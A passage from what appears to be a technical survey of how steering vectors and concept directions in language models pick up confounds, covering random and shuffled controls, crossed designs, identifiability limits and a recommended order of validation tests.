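Naming is different, because the researchers mark the answer against the label they gave the vector. If the vector is impure, a correct answer can be marked wrong, or a wrong process can yield the right answer. The "evil" persona vector contains a good deal of dread, so a model that reported a thought about dread would be marked wrong for what might be the more accurate description. A vector that makes the model more likely to say "bread" can also produce the right name even if the model hasn't recognised any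 thought of bread. The naming rate therefore depends on both the model's ability and the quality of the vectors, and either could explain why Qwen never identifies "cats" or "bread".

Researchers score what a model is "thinking about" by the similarity between an activation h and a concept vector v, as Lindsey did when he told models to think about aquariums. Changing the baseline words shifts every concept vector by the same amount. If the score is the dot product h · v, this can change each score but not the difference between the scores for two words. With cosine similarity, the shift cancels only approximately in that difference, because it also changes the vectors' lengths. An unwanted component in only one word's vector doesn't cancel with either measure. If the aquarium vector includes preparation to talk about aquariums, for example, a high score may mean that the model is preparing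 to talk about them.

The most ambitious claim is that a model can identify what its own internal states represent, for instance that it can tell when one represents bread. Injection experiments can support this claim only if the injected state resembles the one that represents bread without injection. To test the claim, an experimenter would have to find such states while the model processes ordinary text, measure how strongly they represent bread, and check whether the model's reports rise and fall with that measurement, including when the text gives no hint of bread. The measurement would use the bread vector, so any confound in the vector would also affect the standard for judging the reports.

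## What exposed the confounds, and how to test a direction

Nearly every direction so far contained something besides its intended concept, or had an effect that the concept doesn't explain. The table lists the main cases.

| Intended concept | What else turned up | What revealed it | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Word association, which agrees with truth in affirmed statements and opposes it in negated ones | Negated statements | Firm, in several model families |
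| Truth, with negation balanced | Agreement with the prompt | Prompts under which the true answer breaks an instruction | Firm for probes, hardly tested for differences of means |
| Sycophancy and similar traits | The answer letter and the prompt format | Results for each question, and vectors from seven formats | Firm that both matter, but their share of each vector is unknown |
| Logical reasoning | A preference for the word "contradiction" | Problems the model already solved (Cross-Rule Transfer) | Fairly firm, in one small model |
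| Antonyms | Question format and language | Vectors from three formats | Firm, but for function vectors, which are not differences of means |
| Corrigibility | Features that came from the SAE's offset and not from the vector | The same SAE applied to a vector of zeros | Firm |
| "Evil" | Dread and theatrical villainy | Comparison with named features, and replies that were gloomy but not evil | Moderate, since the second test was informal |
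| "Unsafe" | Refusal, and topics such as hacking | An SAE trained on differences, and removal of parts | Fairly firm for refusal, weak for the exact list of parts |
| AxBench's 500 concepts | GPT-4o mini's writing style | Only the recipe for the texts | Likely, but untested |
| Bread and other words | A shared axis from "confused" to "facts", and readiness to say the word | Comparison of 500 vectors, and swapped components | Firm for the axis in one model, partly inferred for readiness |
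| An injected thought | A tendency to answer "yes" | Questions about other things | Firm in a small model, partial in large ones |

### Where the cases differ

The preference for "contradiction", the answer letters and GPT-4o mini's style are confounds in the examples, so an experimenter can in principle remove them by choosing other examples.

The "unsafe" vector includes refusal. Refusal is a real feature, and a larger collection of unsafe conversations would contain it too, so the experimenter has to separate it from the rest of the vector.

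The problem with the truth direction from affirmed statements is dependence on context. No part of it looks wrong until someone negates the statements.

In the injection experiments, some of the effect came from the intervention itself. For example, the steered models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reported injections in another model. Using a vector that represented bread more purely wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

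### New texts, removal and word lists

Testing a direction on unseen texts only helps if some of them contain the concept without the suspected confound, or the confound without the concept. AxBench's test texts were new but had the same style confound as its training texts.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tests an anti-sycophancy vector made with the two-answer recipe. The vector should make a model prefer facts to the user's opinion, but it might just make the model contradict people. To separate these effects, the paper uses two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who is wrong and one with a user who is right. It tests two models and scores each in two ways. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong but worsened three of them when the user was right, which looks more like contradiction than respect for facts.

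Human ratings of free text gave different results. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had failed on both scores, steering raised the rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 points when the user was right. Steering had almost no effect in Qwen3-14B. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the conclusion about a vector, even with a good control.

If an experimenter suspects a particular component, they can delete it. With c as the suspected direction, scaled to length 1, the formula is

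v′ = v − (v · c) c

In the earlier example with 250 texts on each side, v was (1, 2), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the concept. Subtracting the average informal text from the average formal one in the same data gives (0.5, 4). This formality direction is also confounded, because most of the formal texts are positive examples. Deleting it from v leaves about (0.74, −0.09), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the concept. Removal can work with a slightly wrong formality direction, but here it shortens the concept part of v by a quarter, and it would delete more if the two features pointed in similar directions. A fair test also deletes a random component of the same size, to check whether losing any component would have the same effect.

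Vocabulary readout applies the model's output layer directly to the vector and lists the words it favours. It takes little compute and can expose an obvious word preference. An unhelpful list means little, because later layers can turn a vector into words that aren't on the list. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports related words for its antonym vector ("lesser", "counterpart", "wrong" and "negate") and its capital-cities vector ("Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris"). The English-to-French vector gave mostly fragments and stray symbols, yet adding it after 'The word "daily" means' made the model write "tous les jours", French for "every day".

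### Random and shuffled vectors

The usual control for steering is to add a random vector of the same length. This tests whether any vector of that length would have had the same effect.

Random vectors can have considerable effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at double that. The probe direction's effect was larger by 24 and 34 points, so the main result held. But the effect of a single random vector is weak evidence of what others would do.

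Tuning can also make random vectors look useful. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) searched for the best layer, strength and position for both its language vectors and random vectors. On maths problems in 12 languages, the language vectors scored 65.87 and the random ones 62.43. If it had tuned only the language vectors, the random ones might have scored lower, making the language vectors look better than they are.

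Luo and colleagues compared the real vector with 320 random ones in Qwen3-14B. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so the team scaled each vector until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount. The real vector raised the anti-sycophancy score by 4.23, and no random vector raised it more. The random vectors raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much.

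That 1.12 must come from the disturbance alone, which reduced sycophancy. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so effects that reverse with the sign should average to zero. The real vector did much more than disturb the model, because its exact opposite changed the score by −3.90. Steering in both directions is an easy way to separate the part of the effect that depends on sign from the part that doesn't. Half the difference between the two effects gives the first part, 4.07, and half their sum gives the second, 0.17.

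Random vectors are nearly at right angles to the real one, so beating them doesn't show that the real one is special. Luo and colleagues also tried vectors closer to it:

| Average cosine with the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector with a cosine of 0.30 had nearly three quarters of the effect. These vectors were made in three different ways, and the results cover one trait at one layer, so the exact curve may not hold elsewhere. If a similar curve does hold, a badly confounded vector could steer almost as well as a pure one, and steering strength would be nearly useless for telling them apart.

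*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes two controls. A random vector that varies like ordinary activations tests whether any typical direction moves the output. Shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure produces the effect without the concept.

Shuffled vectors often stay close to the real one. Luo and colleagues reversed the sign of each pair's difference dᵢ by coin toss before averaging. They then scaled the result, and a quarter of these vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. The four that beat it all had cosines above 0.8. The reason is simple algebra. With n pairs, the leftover along v shrinks as 1/√n, but so does the rest of the shuffled vector, so scaling cancels the shrinkage. The typical size of the cosine is about

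A = √(mean of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(mean of |dᵢ|²)

where u is v scaled to length 1. In this case A was 0.61. More pairs don't help, and the control gets weaker as directional agreement rises. This is probably also why a shuffled vector "repaired" the logic problems.

Reversing exactly half the pairs should help, because the part of the difference that all pairs share then cancels. Luo and colleagues used this design in a later experiment. Either way, experimenters who shuffle should draw many shuffles and report each one's cosine with v, which requires no more model runs.

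### A two-by-two design

Most of these tests look for confounds after the vector exists. A crossed design prevents a known one from entering. The experimenter collects texts in four groups, with the concept present or absent and the style formal or informal, and takes the difference of means within each style:

d_F = mean(present, formal) − mean(absent, formal)

d_I = mean(present, informal) − mean(absent, informal)

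v = (d_F + d_I) / 2

Here are the four averages for the earlier example, with the concept on the first axis and formality on the second:

| Style | Present | Absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Informal | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Formality cancels within each row, so v is (1, 0), which is exactly the concept. The groups don't need to be the same size. The original data had 200 formal and 50 informal positives, and 75 formal and 175 informal negatives. Labelling the same 500 texts by style and taking the difference of means within each style gives (1, 0) instead of (1, 2), up to noise. Because some groups are small, the standard error on the concept axis rises, but only from 0.089 to 0.105.

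Comparing the two differences can also show that a concept's direction depends on context. If the concept also adds 1 along a third axis in formal texts and subtracts 1 along it in informal ones, then d_F is (1, 0, 1) and d_I is (1, 0, −1). These are at right angles, but their average is still (1, 0, 0), which doesn't show the dependence. The average contains only the part of the concept that both styles share, and half of (d_F − d_I) gives the part that changes with style.

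Truth and negation are a real example of this. The average of the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is the general truth direction, and half their difference is the part that flips sign under negation.

Noise also lowers the cosine between d_F and d_I, so the experimenter needs to compare it with the cosine between two vectors computed from random halves of the formal texts. If the cosine is 0.95 between the formal halves and 0.60 between the two styles, the concept depends on style. If both cosines are 0.60, the experimenter needs more texts.

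*What Does Activation Steering Control?* used a much larger crossed design to test finished vectors. It combined six assignments of meanings to answers, three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six orders of the rows, for 108 conditions. A vector made when C stood for the target answer also tended to favour Z and 3, wherever they appeared in the list. Its effect was therefore closer to favouring the third symbol of a series than to favouring the letter C. Detecting this required varying both the symbols and the order of the rows.

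Crossing cancels only the properties that the experimenter has thought of and labelled. The number of groups also doubles with each two-way property, so a concept and five such properties need 64 groups. Some groups may have very few examples, such as the misjudged valid inferences needed to balance the logic vector.

### What behaviour cannot determine

Suppose each activation has three numbers and the rest of the model uses only the first two. Steering with (1, 2, 0) and steering with (1, 2, 5) then produce identical outputs, so we cannot determine from the outputs which vector is right.

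Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this example. The paper has also circulated with "Non-Identifiability" in its title. Let J be the table of how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes. For weak steering, the change in the scores is about αJv. If some v₀ has Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

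and v + v₀ steers exactly like v. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts vary enough to bring out the concept, and that steering can affect the output at all. These assumptions don't guarantee that v₀ exists. With roughly 50,000 possible tokens and 4,000 numbers per activation, J could respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect that it effectively responds to far fewer, which is plausible, but they don't measure this. The same v₀ would also have to leave the output unchanged on every prompt. Their second argument relies on transforming the activations and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate, but they concede that nobody can do this to a finished model without changing it. The result is therefore approximate in practice. Many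 directions probably have little effect, so many different vectors steer almost alike.

The proof is also narrower than its conclusion may suggest because it counts two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs, even when the researcher can read the activations. A difference of means is computed from activations and is unique for a given set of examples. A researcher could also use ordinary activations to choose between (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) by checking whether the third number changes when the concept appears.

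#### The 95 to 100% figure

Venkatesh and Kurapath write in their abstract that "orthogonal perturbations" achieve 95–100% of the original steering efficacy. The percentages, which run from 95.6% to 101.5%, are for a random vector perpendicular to v, used alone. The phrase could also suggest adding such a vector to v, which they tested separately for formality, politeness and humour in two models. Average scores with and without the added vector differed by only 0.05 to 0.16 standard deviations.

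Text steered with a random vector scored as formal as text steered with the formality vector, probably because neither vector changed the score much. The score is a rough count of formal and informal markers, combined with features such as sentence length, and the table of percentages has no unsteered score for comparison. Formality scores also seem to have been around 0.9 out of 1, so steering had little room to raise them.

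A second test in the paper compares the models' next-token scores. Adding the random perpendicular component to v changed these scores 49% to 90% as much as replacing v with a random vector did. The proof concerns components with Jv₀ = 0, which would not have changed the scores. The random components did change them, so the experiment is not evidence for or against the proof.

#### Restoring uniqueness

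Venkatesh and Kurapath list four extra conditions that would help to pin down the vector:

- The features vary independently, and at most one of them follows a normal distribution.
- The true vector has only a few non-zero numbers, and the measured outputs are varied enough to find them.
- The researcher has several sets of texts in which accidental correlations change but the concept's role does not.
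- The vector at each layer has a known relation to the vector at the next.

They test none of these conditions. They also note in their appendix that the third recovers the concept only up to a transformation, and that the fourth narrows the candidates but not always to one. The first seems unrealistic for traits such as formality and politeness, which tend to go together. The third is the most practical, because experimenters can arrange it by crossing the concept with its likely confounds.

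### Pushing an activation and measuring the response

Another approach is to test whether later layers respond more to one direction than to others. Small changes to the activations in most directions seem to have little effect on later layers, so a direction that does have an effect may be one the model uses.

In a preliminary experiment, researchers tested difference-of-means directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. They computed directions for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female, each from 30 matched prompts per side. At an early layer, they rotated activations towards each direction by increasing angles, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved.

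The difference-of-means directions produced a response at much smaller angles than random directions. SAE features mostly behaved like random directions, even when the researchers chose features that were active on Mandarin text and pushed English activations towards them. The ordering was the same with other measures of the response and at a later layer.

This is good evidence that the model is sensitive to a difference-of-means direction, but little evidence that the direction encodes only the intended concept. The direction from English to Mandarin includes everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, so it points towards real activations, while a single SAE feature may cover only a small part of that change. A confounded direction such as (1, 2) would also pass, provided that later layers respond to formality. Comparing the direction with that of a known confound would test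 for this.

#### Angle and length

Ordinary steering changes two things at once. If an activation has length r and is at right angles to v, adding α units along v gives it a cosine with v of

α / √(r² + α²)

and a new length of √(r² + α²). With α = 50, an activation of length 50 ends up with a cosine of 0.71 and grows by 41%. One of length 100 ends up with a cosine of 0.45 and grows by 12%. The same strength is therefore a different intervention at different tokens, and a change in the output could come from either the turn or the stretch.

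Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of an activation's direction and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the direction did almost as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only the length were near chance. They then held the activation's cosine with a difference-of-means direction fixed and varied its length. This had little effect on how strongly the text showed the concept, but it affected fluency. At high steering strength, a modest increase in length reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8.

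At a cosine of 0.7, activations 20% longer than normal gave the best perplexity in every case. That was the longest setting tested, so the best length may be greater.

A comparison between two vectors should therefore report both the angle and the length that each one produces. Otherwise a vector's direction may seem to damage the text when the damage comes only from the length of the resulting activations. Separating angle from length would also be useful in injection experiments. If a model reports a thought when the injection lengthens its activations, but not when it turns them by the same angle at constant length, the report probably depends on the abnormal length rather than the concept.

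### Building the contrasts automatically

Good contrast sets take a lot of work to write, which is one reason confounds are so common. AutoLexSteer, the method by Wang and colleagues that contrasts "bank" with "treasury", automates the work. It finds related words in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and has GPT-4o write 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. Four filters then remove pairs that give the answer away, fail GPT-4o's checks, produce activations that a probe can't separate, or nearly repeat another pair. About 130 pairs remain.

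The probe filter drops pairs that carry no usable signal, but a consistent confound would help a pair to pass.

The method also works for behaviour. To get a refusal vector, Wang and colleagues contrasted clues for "refusal" with clues for "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", and compared the result with a vector from the two-answer recipe. A judge rated Llama 3.1 8B's replies from 0 to 2:

| Behaviour and prompts | No steering | Two-answer vector | Clue-list vector |
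|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmful requests | 0.46 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Refusal, harmless requests | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Honesty, misleading claims by the user | 0.39 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| Honesty, reasonable opinions | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Lower values are better in the second and fourth rows, because refusing a harmless request or disputing a reasonable opinion is a side effect. The clue-list vectors produced more of the intended effect and about half the side effects. Weaker steering can't explain both, so these vectors seem cleaner. This may be partly because the clue lists contain no answer letters.

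Automatic construction also makes it easy to build several vectors for one concept and compare them. Wang and colleagues made five for "bank", each against a different word, and found cosines of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between them. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and its own separate part, and all these parts are at right angles to each other, the shared part makes up about 35% of each vector's squared length. In the average of the five vectors, it makes up about 73%. This may be why averaged vectors steered better, with a mean score of 1.46 over 15 target words, compared with 1.28 for vectors made against one word.

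When vectors from different contrast sets agree, the agreement is unlikely to be an accident of one set, but it could still come from a confound that all the sets share. Wang and colleagues chose common words as targets and contrasted them with many rarer ones, such as "brokerage" and "perfidy". Every vector for "bank" may therefore partly encode that the word is common, and averaging the vectors would strengthen that component too. Contrasting "bank" with other common words would test this.

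### An order for the tests

The tests an experimenter needs depend on the claim. Each step below assumes the ones before it.

1. **Before computing anything**, list the properties that could differ between the two sets of texts. Cross the most likely one or two with the concept, and train a classifier on those properties alone, without activations, as a baseline.
2. **To claim that a direction detects a concept**, test it on new texts in which the concept and its likely confounds disagree, and compare it with the baseline.
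3. **To claim that it steers**, compare it with many random vectors that have had the same tuning and disturb the model equally. Steer in both directions, and report results for individual prompts as well as the average.
4. **To claim that it steers through the concept**, use mirrored prompts, such as right and wrong users, and tasks that share the same possible answers. Delete the suspected component and check which effect disappears.
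5. **To claim that it is the same concept everywhere**, build it separately in several styles, formats or languages. Compare the vectors with one another and with vectors from random halves of one set.
6. **To claim that the model uses it**, measure it in ordinary activations and delete it there. The model should lose the concept and keep the confounds, on texts where the two vary independently.
7. **To claim that a model recognises an injected concept**, run the introspection controls with the same vectors as the main experiment, and include injections that change only the length of the activations.

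The first two steps are enough if the goal is only a working filter for harmful requests, but calling the direction the model's representation of harm requires the first six.
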